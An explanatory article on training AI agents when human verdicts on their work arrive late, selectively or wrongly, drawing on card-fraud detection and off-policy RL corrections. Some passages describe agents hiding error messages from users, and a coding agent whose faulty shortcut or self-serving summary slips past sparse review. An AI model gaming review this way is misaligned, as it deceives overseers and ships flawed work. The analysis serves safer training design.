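# Training AI agents on rewards that depend on late and selective human verdicts

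## What it means for a reward to wait on a human verdict

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score called the reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In a board game or a simulation, the rules determine the reward immediately and every time. Companies now use the same method to train AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. For much of that work, no rule determines the reward, so a person must first examine the finished work and judge it. This verdict may come weeks later, may be given in only one case in ten, and may be wrong.

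### Learning from a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. Its *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability at each temperature. It earns a *reward* of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The early policy is close to random, so the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the thermostat learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and keep it off when the room is warm, because those actions brought more reward.

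With a language model, the policy is the model itself, a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. A *policy-gradient* update adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) after each batch of attempts:

change in weights ∝ (reward − b) × ∇ log π(actions | task)

The last factor is the direction that the weights would have to move to make the actions just taken more probable. The bracket sets how far they move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. The *baseline* b is roughly the reward one would have expected anyway. Subtracting it makes individual updates much less erratic and, if b does not depend on the action, leaves the average update unchanged.

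A common method is to let the agent try the same task several times and use the mean reward of the other attempts as the baseline for each one. Suppose the agent tries four times and succeeds once. Subtracting the baseline from the reward gives 1 − 0 = 1 for the successful attempt and 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 for each failure, so the update makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures slightly less likely. But if the person who would approve the successful attempt has not reviewed it yet, and the training program records a zero in the meantime, all four differences are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

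Late verdicts also make training data *stale*, or off-policy, and using such data requires a correction. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that, in the simplest form of the method, responses from the current model can be used for only one update. The formula averages over what the current policy does, but a verdict that arrives after three weeks is about the work of an earlier version.

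### From comparisons to long tasks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of problems for which nobody could write down a reward. Lambert describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The developers first train a model on about 10,000 examples of requests with good answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same request, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that reads a request and an answer and returns a score s. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

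P(a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and policy-gradient updates train the language model to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this final stage.

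The reward model lets the developers keep the reward close to what people prefer while asking people less often. People make their comparisons before the last stage begins, so the language model gets each score within moments instead of waiting for a person. But the reward still depends on those earlier comparisons, because the reward model has to generalise from the answers that people compared. If the developers want to refine it on the updated model's answers, they need new comparisons first.

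In standard RLHF, an episode is one request and one answer, but an agent on a long task may take hundreds of actions before there is anything to judge. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) describes the usual framework, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The agent alternates between actions and observations until it finishes. A fixed program then returns a reward of 1 or 0 without waiting for a human verdict, for instance by checking the final answer to a math problem or running tests on code.

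That works where someone can write the checking program. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Edke and Amer, 2026) covers agents that rewrite search queries in financial services, where only a subject expert can tell whether a rewritten query is good. Experts have little time, and their answer is a matter of degree. The paper's method turns a small, fixed amount of expert judgment into a much more detailed reward and combines it with automatic measures of retrieval. Recall among the top three results improved by up to 6% over training on sparse rewards. This is a sensible way to stretch scarce verdicts, though a fixed set of judgments can go out of date as the agent's behaviour changes.

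### Four questions between an action and its reward

*Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) models how an event becomes a training label in card fraud, where labels come from investigators and from chargebacks (reversals of a payment after the cardholder complains). A fraud label reaches the training data only if the payment went through, somebody reported the fraud, and the report arrived before training, and even then the label may be wrong.

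An agent's work gets a human verdict only if it is selected for review, much as a payment can be found fraudulent only if it goes through. The analogy is imperfect because a declined payment never happens, so nobody can find out whether it would have been fraudulent, while unreviewed code still exists and a person can review it later.

Let x be a case, meaning the task and everything recorded about the agent's work on it. Let Y be 1 if the work is good and 0 if it is not, and let V be the verdict, coded the same way. The *verification latency* τ is the time between an action and the arrival of its verdict, and Δ is the time between the action and the training run.

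| Question | Symbol | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone choose the case for review? | A = 1 if yes | e(x) |
| Does the reviewer ever report a result? | R = 1 if yes | r(x), among chosen cases |
| Has the result arrived by training time? | M = 1 if τ ≤ Δ | m(x, Δ), the *maturity*, among reported cases |
| Is the result right? | V = Y if yes | 1 − ε₊ for bad work, 1 − ε₋ for good work |

ε₊ is the chance that bad work passes, and ε₋ is the chance that good work fails. Training can use a verdict only if the first three answers are all yes, which Dhama writes as O = A·R·M. This has probability q(x) = e(x)·r(x)·m(x, Δ). The *review probability*, e(x)·r(x), is the chance that the case receives a verdict, however late. Verdicts that exist only because some decision led to a check are *selective labels*.

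If the answer to any of these questions is "no", the later ones have no answer, and different kinds of "no" can look identical at training time. For example, if an engineer accepted a review and the result field is empty, the engineer may still be reading, or may have moved to another team and forgotten the review. The first case concerns M and the second concerns R, and waiting will resolve only the first.

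The last question matters even when reviewers are conscientious. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software and can redirect error messages to hide them from the user. A person comparing two failed installations, one with a visible error and one with a clean log, may reasonably prefer the one with the clean log. If people saw everything and chose between runs as the standard model assumes, their comparisons would in principle be enough to identify the best policy. This is no longer guaranteed when they see only part of the work.

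### What sets a late verdict apart

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) distinguishes sparse rewards from late ones. A reward is *sparse* when the designers cannot say what each step is worth and put all the reward in one place, usually the end. A reward is *late* when it belongs to a definite step but the agent receives it only some steps afterwards. Scoring intermediate steps helps with sparseness, but not with lateness if the same overworked person has to do the scoring. Writing on agents tends to treat several such difficulties as one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), for example, lists "sparse, delayed reward signals" as a single challenge of the field.

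A late reward leaves the best policy unchanged. According to Liotet, it mostly slows learning and usually has little effect on final performance. When an action's effect comes late, however, the best policy itself changes. A thermostat whose heater starts ten minutes after the command, for example, has to act before the room gets cold. Liotet proves that longer delays of this kind lower the best total reward that any policy can reach.

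That is reassuring, but it assumes that every reward eventually arrives and that the trainers can match it to the action that earned it. When people check only some of an agent's work, some rewards never arrive.

Other rewards are noisy but immediate, like those of a thermostat with an unreliable thermometer. If the errors fall evenly in both directions whatever the agent does, they average out over enough episodes. Missing verdicts can cause errors that don't average out. Dhama proves that a fraud rate estimated only from the labels that arrive has a bias that does not shrink as the sample grows.

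Four cases show where the lines run.

A chess program plays sixty moves and gets a single reward, for a win or a loss, when the game ends. The reward is very sparse, and it is hard to work out which moves deserved the credit. But every game has a result, which is correct and available at once. The answer to all four questions is yes, and no one has to deliver a verdict.

An agent finishes a code change on the 1st of the month, and a maintainer accepts it into the main codebase on the 15th. The verdict came late, but the effect of the action did not, since the code was as good or bad on the 1st as on the 15th. With weekly training, M is 0 for the first two runs and 1 from then on. The reward is also sparse, because one decision covers hundreds of actions, and it can be wrong if the maintainer missed a fault in the change.

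**A refund that nobody ever audits.** A customer-service agent pays out a refund that may have broken company policy. The money leaves immediately, but no verdict will arrive because A = 0. The verdict is missing rather than late, so waiting longer raises m(x, Δ) but does not change e(x). If the company never audits refunds below $50, it will still have no verdicts on them after a year.

Suppose an agent gives a 70% chance that a parliament will pass a certain bill by June, six months away. Everyone agrees on how to score the forecast, someone will certainly score it, and the score will almost certainly be right, so lateness is almost the only problem. But the delay can still bias training. If the bill passes in February, the question resolves then, while a "no" has to wait for the deadline. In a batch of such questions, the first results are all "yes", and an agent trained on them alone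 would learn to predict that bills pass.

### The running example

People can review a chat answer in a minute or two. The work that agents now deliver takes much longer to check, and there is more of it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Gear Live (2026) quotes a definition of the intern's work that includes "tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days." In January 2026, METR, which measures agents by how long their tasks take people, increased the number of tasks in its test suite that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

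The volume of agent work has grown just as quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents at OpenAI's research organisation were still doing less work than people in June, but now log 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. At the current ratio, researchers who did nothing but review would have about two and a half hours for each agent-workday. Quick feedback from users helps for now. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor's coding agent gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect feedback to become less frequent, though clearer, as background tasks get longer.

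At a hypothetical company, a coding agent completes 10,000 software tasks a month, and engineers can review about 1,000 of them. Each task begins with a written request and ends with a code change and the agent's summary of what it did. An engineer who reviews the change records a pass or a fail, sometimes the same day and sometimes weeks later.

The sum of e(x) over the month's tasks is about 1,000, an average of 0.1 per task. Different ways of choosing which tasks to read can give this average. The engineers could choose tasks at random, so that e(x) = 0.1 for every task. They could read every change to the payment code and no change to the documentation, so that e(x) is 1 for payment code and 0 for documentation. Or they could read the tasks where the agent reports a problem in its summary, in which case what the agent writes about its own work affects whether anyone checks it.

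## How card-fraud systems learn from late and partial labels

Fraud teams at card companies also have far more cases than they can check. A dataset from the payment company Worldline covers about 160,000 online payments a day from September 2013 to January 2014. About 300 a day were fraudulent, and investigators had time to check roughly 100 cards. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, who worked in Brussels, in Milan and at Worldline, wrote two papers on how such a system gets its labels, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015) and the longer *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017).

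### From a payment to a label

When someone tries to pay, the terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active. Blocking rules come next. Investigators write these if-then statements by hand, for example to refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website. A payment that passes both checks goes through.

The system then adds information about the cardholder's habits, such as average weekly spending and the place of the last purchase. More hand-written rules score the payment. For example, a rule might give 0.95 to a payment made within an hour of another payment on a different continent. A *classifier*, a model that estimates the probability of fraud, also scores the payment. It can combine many more signals than a rule can, and it is the only part of the system that learns from labels automatically.

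The highest-scoring payments become *alerts*. An investigator phones the cardholder, finds out whether the payment was theirs, and records it as fraudulent or genuine. If it was fraud, the investigator blocks the card. Investigators also check the card's other recent payments, so one phone call can produce several labels.

Cardholders find other frauds when they read their statements and dispute a payment, which can take weeks, including the paperwork. Most payments are never disputed, and the system counts these as genuine after a set period, so a "genuine" label usually means only that nobody complained. Most of the experiments in the two papers use a period of seven days, and some use 15. They simplify the process by having all the labels for a day arrive together at the end of that period. In practice, according to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024),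 fraud labels arrive quickly, while most genuine labels arrive only when the period ends.

Late labels remain a problem in recent work, including *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026). Until the labels arrive, nobody can directly measure how well the classifier is doing (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026).

### The alert-feedback loop

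Let k be the number of alerts that investigators can handle in a day, and δ the waiting period in days. Each night the system trains a new classifier. On day t, last night's classifier ranks the payments by their estimated probability of fraud, and the top k become alerts. By the end of the day, two sets of labels have arrived:

- *feedback*, Fₜ: labels from the investigators for payments on the cards they checked that day
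- *delayed labels*, Dₜ₋δ: labels for every payment authorised δ days earlier, whether or not anyone checked it

Last night's classifier determined which payments the investigators would look at, and their answers will train tonight's version. This dependence is called the alert-feedback loop. In the notation of the previous section, e(x) is 1 for the k payments the classifier ranks highest and 0 for the rest.

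*Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* (Soemers, Brys and colleagues, 2018) describes what can go wrong when fraudsters change their methods. If the classifier gives a new kind of fraud a low score, no investigator sees it, and the classifier trained that night is unlikely to do any better. The error may go uncorrected for up to a week, until cardholders notice the fraud and complain.

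Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measure success mainly by *alert precision*, the share of the k alerts that turn out to be fraud. They chose this measure because investigators who get too many false alarms may start to ignore alerts. They also report *AUC*, which covers the ranking of all payments rather than only the top. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine payment.

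### Why one pool of labels works badly

In the 2015 paper, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue against putting all the labels into one training set. Feedback is recent, while delayed labels are at least a week old and fraud may have changed since. Frauds can make up half of the feedback or more, but only about 0.2% of the delayed labels. The feedback also consists of payments that a classifier flagged as suspicious. A classifier trained on feedback therefore learns to tell frauds from payments that look like frauds, whereas one trained on delayed labels mostly learns to tell frauds from ordinary payments.

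Investigators' feedback is also a tiny share of the pooled labels. The 2015 experiments combined 700 labels from investigators with about 2.6 million delayed ones. The classifier was a random forest that averaged the estimates of 100 decision trees. To make up for the rarity of fraud, each tree was trained on all the frauds in the pool and an equally large random sample of genuine payments, about 5,000 of each. Only about 300 of the genuine payments in the pool were recent false alarms that investigators had cleared, so a tree's sample included fewer than one of them on average, although these are the cases that could train the classifier not to repeat the same false alarms.

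The remedy in both papers is to train one classifier on feedback and another on delayed labels, and to average their estimates:

P(fraud | x) = ½ P_feedback(fraud | x) + ½ P_delayed(fraud | x)

In practice, a payment needs a high score from both classifiers to reach the top 100. The researchers tried adjusting the weights each day based on each classifier's performance the day before, but this worked no better than a plain average. Even choosing the best weight for each day in hindsight improved results very little, and the best weight for the feedback classifier averaged about 0.52.

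### Results on 76.6 million payments

The 2017 experiments covered 21.8 million payments from 2013–14 and 54.8 million from 2014–15. The researchers retrained every classifier daily, allowed 100 card checks a day, and set the waiting period to seven days. They also included an idealized classifier that receives the correct label for every payment of the past week.

| Training labels | Alert precision, 2013–14 | Alert precision, 2014–15 | AUC, 2013–14 | AUC, 2014–15 |
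|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and delayed labels, separate classifiers averaged | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| All labels, immediately (ideal) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Feedback and delayed labels, pooled | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Separating the labels raised the number of frauds per 100 alerts from 54 to 75 in the earlier data and from 61 to 77 in the later data. Precision varied widely from day to day (standard deviation about 0.2) because the number of frauds did too. Statistical tests still supported the ranking of the classifiers, although the researchers note that results on neighbouring days are not independent.

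The ideal classifier had lower alert precision than the classifier trained on feedback alone, even though it had far more labels and all of them were correct. It also had the best AUC, while the feedback classifier had the worst. Selective labels helped find the 100 most suspicious payments because they came from the part of the ranking where the classifier had to make fine distinctions, but they made it worse at judging payments in general.

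Much of the benefit of separate classifiers seems to come from adapting quickly. In one test, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues placed payments from September 2014 directly after those from October 2013, so that spending and fraud patterns changed abruptly. With separate classifiers, alert precision fell from 0.79 before the change to 0.59 in the month after it. With pooled labels, it fell from 0.76 to 0.39.

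With a 15-day waiting period, delayed labels helped even less. The 2017 paper measures this by *card precision*, which counts each fraudulent card once, however many alerts it causes. In the 2014–15 data, a classifier retrained every day on delayed labels reached 0.24, barely above the 0.23 of a classifier that was never retrained. The average of the feedback and delayed classifiers reached 0.38, no worse than with a seven-day wait, probably because the researchers also doubled the number of days of feedback used for training.

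They then tried to correct for the selection of alerts with *importance weighting*, which is closely related to inverse-probability weighting. Each payment in the feedback gets the weight

w = P(chosen) / P(chosen | x, y)

so a payment that was unlikely to be chosen counts for more. Here y is the label, fraudulent or genuine. The correction made the feedback classifier worse. Alert precision fell from 0.73 to 0.59 in the earlier data and from 0.73 to 0.68 in the later data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that the riskiest payments are the likeliest to be chosen, so they get the smallest weights, and the classifier learns less from the frauds it most needs to recognise. The weighted version also used a different type of random forest, which may account for part of the drop.

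Their explanation accounts better for the drop in alert precision than for the drop in AUC, which fell to 0.85 in both datasets. A correction that makes the training data more like the whole stream should have raised AUC. The correction was probably also limited by missing coverage, because most payments outside the top alerts had no chance of investigation and reweighting the feedback cannot supply them. As a check, the researchers replaced the feedback with a random sample of payments above €500. The weighting did help there, even though the sample had no payments below €500, so missing coverage can't be the whole explanation.

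### Should investigators check some payments just to learn?

A fraud team can use part of its alert budget for *exploration*, checking payments because their labels might improve the classifier rather than because they look fraudulent. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 12 million Worldline payments over 60 days. Their baseline sent the 100 riskiest payments to investigators each day. The alternatives sent the 95 riskiest and used the other five alerts for exploration.

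Exploration did not help. Choosing the five payments at random or with a method for finding unusual payments gave significantly lower precision than the baseline. Choosing the payments that the classifier was least sure about brought no improvement. With about 0.2% of payments fraudulent, 300 random checks over 60 days would find 0.6 frauds on average.

A method that used no alerts worked better. Each day, the researchers took 1,000 random payments that nobody had reviewed and added them to the training set as genuine. About two of them would be frauds, but the rest gave the classifier examples of ordinary payments. Precision rose by 5.84%. Removing some of the investigators' false alarms from the training set made the results worse, which fits the idea that false alarms are especially informative.

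*Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) similarly found that several strategies never made up for the frauds they missed early on, when they spent their first 100 checks on exploration before switching to the riskiest payments.

Other studies support exploration. Soemers and colleagues grouped payments with a decision tree and used a bandit algorithm, a method for balancing exploration against immediate reward, to choose which group to investigate next. On two days of real payments, with one investigation every 800 seconds, this method had recovered significantly more money by the end than models trained once in advance. It also did better in simulations where fraudsters changed their behaviour after being caught. However, the gains cannot be attributed to exploration alone, because only the bandit kept learning after each investigation.

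Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, show more directly how a classifier can get stuck. They simulate insurance claims with two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The probability of fraud is

P(fraud) = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and both true weights are 1. An insurer that always investigates the likeliest fraud picks a claim with x₁ = x₂ = 1 every time. For that claim only the sum θ₁ + θ₂ matters, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the results exactly as well as 1 and 1. After 1,000 investigations in each of 50 runs, the estimates had settled on wrong values. When the insurer instead chose claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted risk, the estimates approached the true weights. Real claims are never this uniform, so the example is extreme, but it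 shows why more data of the same kind may not help.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from how long the tests last and how much fraud changes in that time. Carcillo and colleagues had 60 days and could spare only five alerts a day. Sundong Kim and colleagues, in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, used several years of customs data from three countries. They found that inspecting a mixture of likely frauds and uncertain items "will eventually outperform" inspecting likely frauds only. Exploration catches less fraud at first, and its benefits may not show within two months.

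Random checks can also be used to measure a classifier rather than improve it. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) uses them to decide when a company may approve or block payments without human review. Staff audit random cases, and the company automates decisions for a range of scores only if enough audit results have arrived and show a low error rate. In simulations on three financial datasets, which assumed that risks did not change over time, the company could automate 67% to 84% of cases. People still had to review 24% to 46%, including audits of some automated cases. Too few audits delayed automation, but beyond a certain point, more audits increased the total workload. Deng also proves that past audits cannot guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast it can change.

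### From payments to agents

Most parts of a fraud system have a counterpart in agent training. The classifier corresponds to a reward model, since both estimate what a person would decide about a case. If the company with 10,000 tasks a month uses its reward model to select the 1,000 that look most likely to be faulty, then retrains the model on the engineers' verdicts, it has the same kind of alert-feedback loop as a fraud system.

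Keeping fast and slow verdicts apart may also help in agent training, but there it should be judged by AUC rather than alert precision. A fraud classifier is useful if the top of its ranking is right, whereas a reward model's scores affect the agent's behaviour on every task, including ordinary ones. The classifier trained only on feedback had the lowest AUC.

An *alert* corresponds to an agent episode that someone reviews. One phone call about an alert can settle the status of several payments, but a verdict on a whole episode doesn't show which action caused a problem. Reviewing an episode therefore tends to give less precise information than checking an alert, and it also tends to take longer.

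An *investigator* corresponds to the engineer or other person who grades the agent's work. Both have limited time and attention. *FAA Framework* (2025) lists alert fatigue among the main problems of fraud investigators, and tries to automate most of an investigation with language models. An investigator can phone the cardholder, who usually knows whether they made the payment, but an engineer has no one to ask who already knows whether a code change is good. Unlike an investigator, the engineer may also rely on a summary written by the party being judged, in this case the agent.

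A *chargeback* is like a complaint that arrives after an agent's work is in use, such as a bug report. But cardholders have a good reason to look for payments they didn't make, and card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks. A bug can surface at any time, and the person who reports it may not know that an agent wrote the code. The slow labels in fraud detection also cover every authorised payment, however low its score, so cardholders' complaints can reveal kinds of fraud that the alerts miss. If nobody reviews a piece of agent work, there may be no second source of verdicts to reveal a mistake. A lack of complaints is also better evidence that a payment was genuine than that an agent's work was correct, because about 998 in 1,000 payments are genuine, while an agent may fail at a much larger share of its tasks.

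When a payment is declined, as when a safeguard blocks an agent's attempt to delete a database, nobody sees what would have happened. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes a common remedy, which is to approve a certain percentage of payments whatever their score. This control group gives unbiased labels, but the company has to let some fraud through to get them. Agent developers can sometimes see the result without allowing the harm, by running the blocked action in a disposable copy of the system. Unlike fraud teams, they must also decide what reward a blocked attempt should get. If they give it zero, the agent learns to avoid whatever triggers the safeguard, which may not be the same as avoiding harm.

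### Who produces the cases

Fraud detection differs from agent training in where the cases come from. A fraud classifier judges payments that other people make. Retraining it changes which payments investigators see, but most of the next day's payments still come from ordinary shoppers, who don't know or care how the classifier scores them. Fraudsters do react. Tax and colleagues describe how they modify an attack until it succeeds, and sometimes retry old methods to see whether these still get caught. But fraudsters have to find the classifier's gaps themselves, and training doesn't reward the classifier when they do. If a missed fraud later leads to a chargeback, the payment is labelled as fraud in the training data, and the next classifier can learn to catch that kind of fraud.

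An agent in training produces the cases it is judged on, and every update changes the work it does next. In this respect it is more like the fraudster than the classifier, because training reinforces whatever gets past review, even if the agent does not intend to deceive.

Suppose the coding agent finds a shortcut that always produces faulty code. Engineers review a random tenth of the tasks and catch every fault in the work they review. If the company copies the fraud teams' rule and counts unreviewed work as good, the shortcut earns an average reward of 0.9. An honest attempt at a hard task that succeeds 70% of the time earns 0.97, because engineers review and reject only a tenth of its faulty results. The honest attempt succeeds 70 percentage points more often than the shortcut, but its average reward is only 0.07 higher. If the shortcut also makes the agent's work look routine, and engineers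 review only one in 50 routine tasks, its average reward rises to 0.98. Training then favours the shortcut, and the agent will use it more often in next month's tasks.

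## Delay: training before the verdicts are in

Suppose people eventually find every flaw in the coding agent's work, through reviews, bug reports and failed releases, but this takes months. The company still has to decide when to train. If it trains now, it will reward work whose flaws nobody has found yet, but if it waits, the verdicts will be about an earlier version of the agent.

### Recent work looks better than it is

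Suppose the agent finishes 1,000 tasks in one week and 200 of them contain a flaw. Half of the undiscovered flaws surface every four weeks, and the company counts a task as a pass until someone reports a flaw. After four weeks, 100 flaws have surfaced, so the measured flaw rate is 10%. After eight weeks it is 15%, still below the true 20%. The flaws' maturity m is 0.5 at week four and 0.75 at week eight, and the measured rate is the true rate times m. As with the fraud rates in Dhama's proof, a larger sample would not reduce the error.

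The delay makes newer versions look better even when they aren't. If the company releases a version every four weeks and none is better than the last, a chart of known flaws will still show 15% for the version whose work is eight weeks old and 10% for the next, whose work is four weeks old. The company can avoid this mistake by comparing versions when their work is the same age, as long as flaws surface equally quickly in both.

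The flaws may not all have the same half-life. Suppose half of the 200 are obvious and still have a half-life of four weeks, while the other half are subtle and have a half-life of twelve weeks.

| Age of the work | Obvious flaws found (of 100) | Subtle flaws found (of 100) | Measured flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50 | 21 | 7.1% |
| 8 weeks | 75 | 37 | 11.2% |
| 12 weeks | 88 | 50 | 13.8% |
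| 24 weeks | 98 | 75 | 17.3% |

At week four, an agent with this mix of flaws looks better than one with 200 obvious flaws (7.1% against 10%), although both get a fifth of their tasks wrong.

The mix of flaws in the week-four data affects training more than their total number. The data contain more than twice as many obvious flaws as subtle ones, so training discourages obvious flaws more strongly. If one way of writing code leaves an obvious flaw in 20% of tasks and another leaves a subtle flaw in 30%, their average rewards at week four are 0.90 and 0.94. Training therefore favours the method that produces more flaws, even if the agent does nothing to hide them.

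### Old work comes from a different agent

After 24 weeks, nearly all the obvious flaws have surfaced, but the data are now stale, because the agent has changed in the meantime. The usual correction is to weight each old action by an *importance ratio*:

ρ = π_new(action | situation) / π_old(action | situation)

Here π is the probability each version gives to the action. Suppose the old version took a shortcut in 40% of tasks and the current one takes it in 10%. Each old task done with the shortcut then counts as 0.25 of a task, and each other old task counts as 1.5. If the average reward is 0.5 for the shortcut and 0.8 for the careful method, the old version's average reward was 0.68. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.77, which is the average reward the current version would get.

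The correction becomes less reliable as the new version becomes more different from the old one. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, which are the words or parts of words that a language model writes. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the new version, the product is about 21,000, and if each is 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004. When the ratios vary this much, a few answers dominate the average. The correction also can't provide evidence about actions that the old version never took.

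Developers usually give each token its own ratio instead, and limit how much it can matter. In PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and its relative GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), each token contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

to the quantity that training maximises. A, the *advantage*, is the reward minus the baseline, which GRPO takes from several attempts at the same task and rescales. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. Once a token from a good answer is more than 20% likelier than it was for the old version, the token stops influencing the update. The same happens when a token from a bad answer has become more than 20% less likely. With fresh data, few tokens reach these limits. With old data, more of them are already past the limits when training begins, and their verdicts have no effect.

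Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, examined 90 million training tokens and found that clipping falls most heavily on tokens where the model's predictions were uncertain, which are often the most informative ones. When they removed clipping and trained on data 256 updates old, the model at first did better than with clipping, and sometimes as well as with fresh data, but it later collapsed.

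Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, traced this kind of collapse to particular tokens. Repeated training on a bad answer can make some token in it extremely unlikely. The tokens after it may have ordinary ratios, but those ratios don't reflect that the current model would almost never write the text before them. Ignoring those later tokens prevented the collapse, while ignoring only the extremely unlikely ones did not. The finding seems especially relevant to agents on long tasks, where a verdict is a poor guide to later steps if the current agent would no longer take the earlier ones.

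### How much lag can training tolerate?

Researchers measure this lag in model updates. For *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and varied the number of updates per batch of summaries from 1 to 64. PPO's results were similar with one and two updates, then worsened steadily as the number rose. The decline was smaller for larger models and for online DPO, which trains on the contrast between a better and a worse answer. Generating answers and training at the same time still produced an equally good chatbot, about 40% faster than doing one after the other.

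More recent methods tolerate far longer lags. Tian and colleagues compared refreshing the data every four updates with refreshing it every 1,024. The longer interval lowered standard GRPO's scores on mathematics tests by 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. Their modified version, which loosens the clipping and ignores bad answers that contain an extremely unlikely token, fully recovered the loss in four of five models. Some refreshing still helped, as using four batches of data over 4,096 updates instead of one raised average accuracy from 45.7% to 48.0%. Zheng and colleagues matched the results of fresh data at a lag of 256 updates by excluding only the tokens with the most extreme ratios.

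Much shorter lags can ruin a model if training doesn't correct for them. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) refreshed the answer-generating model once every 96 updates. With uncorrected GRPO, accuracy on grade-school mathematics reached 73% to 74% and then fell to between 10% and 28%. With importance ratios capped at 2, it ended between 76% and 79%. This correction requires the probability the old model gave each token when it wrote the answer. A company that expects verdicts in six weeks should therefore save those probabilities now, or at least keep the old model.

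Pan also found that a setup error could look like a problem with old data. In one series of runs, a faulty queue reused the first batch for 33 updates, and the corrected method's reward later fell to zero. When every update got a new batch with the same lag, the method learned steadily. This is a useful warning for anyone with few verdicts, since the obvious way to get more training out of them is to reuse them.

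The size of each update, set by the learning rate, matters as well as the number of updates between refreshes. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama models with different refresh intervals and learning rates. Whether a run stayed stable depended roughly on the product of the two, so doubling the interval halved the largest safe learning rate. Lowering the learning rate sometimes only delayed collapse. With a refresh every 32 updates, one run collapsed after 32 updates and another, with a learning rate ten times lower, collapsed after 320. Rising reward in the first few hundred updates is therefore weak evidence that the lag is harmless.

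Some apparent effects of lag are due to task difficulty. *DORA* (2026) reports that fresh answers had a pass rate of 58.9% and answers one model version old had 55.6%, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems need longer answers, so the model was more likely to be updated while writing them. Human verdicts probably follow the same pattern, since hard tasks also take longer to review.

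### From minutes to weeks

The lags in these experiments arise because some computers generate answers while others train. They usually last minutes or hours, though Zheng and colleagues mention coding runs of more than 100 minutes as an extreme case. A verdict that takes four weeks is hundreds of times slower, but how stale the work becomes depends on how many updates the company makes in the meantime. If it makes one small update a week, four-week-old work is four updates behind, which is a short lag compared with those in the experiments. If it also trains the agent on automatic tests and makes 100 updates a day, the same work is 2,800 updates behind. At that lag, even Tian and colleagues' modified method began to lose accuracy.

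Other differences are harder to convert. The answer to a mathematics problem doesn't change, but over a few weeks users start to ask for different things, the codebase changes, and reviewers adopt new standards. Importance ratios correct for changes in what the agent does, not for changes in its tasks or in what counts as good work. If the company has also replaced the underlying model, the ratios may be too extreme to use. In the mathematics experiments, a program checked each final answer, so the rewards were reliable even when the data were old, whereas human verdicts can be wrong.

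Late verdicts also delay GRPO because it compares several attempts at the same task, so it must wait for the slowest verdict. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that needs only one attempt per task and uses a second model's prediction of the reward as its baseline. Its developers designed it for systems that update the model as attempts finish, which group comparisons do not fit well, and used it to train the open model GLM-5.2. It might also work well when reviewers are slow, because training could use each verdict as soon as it arrived.

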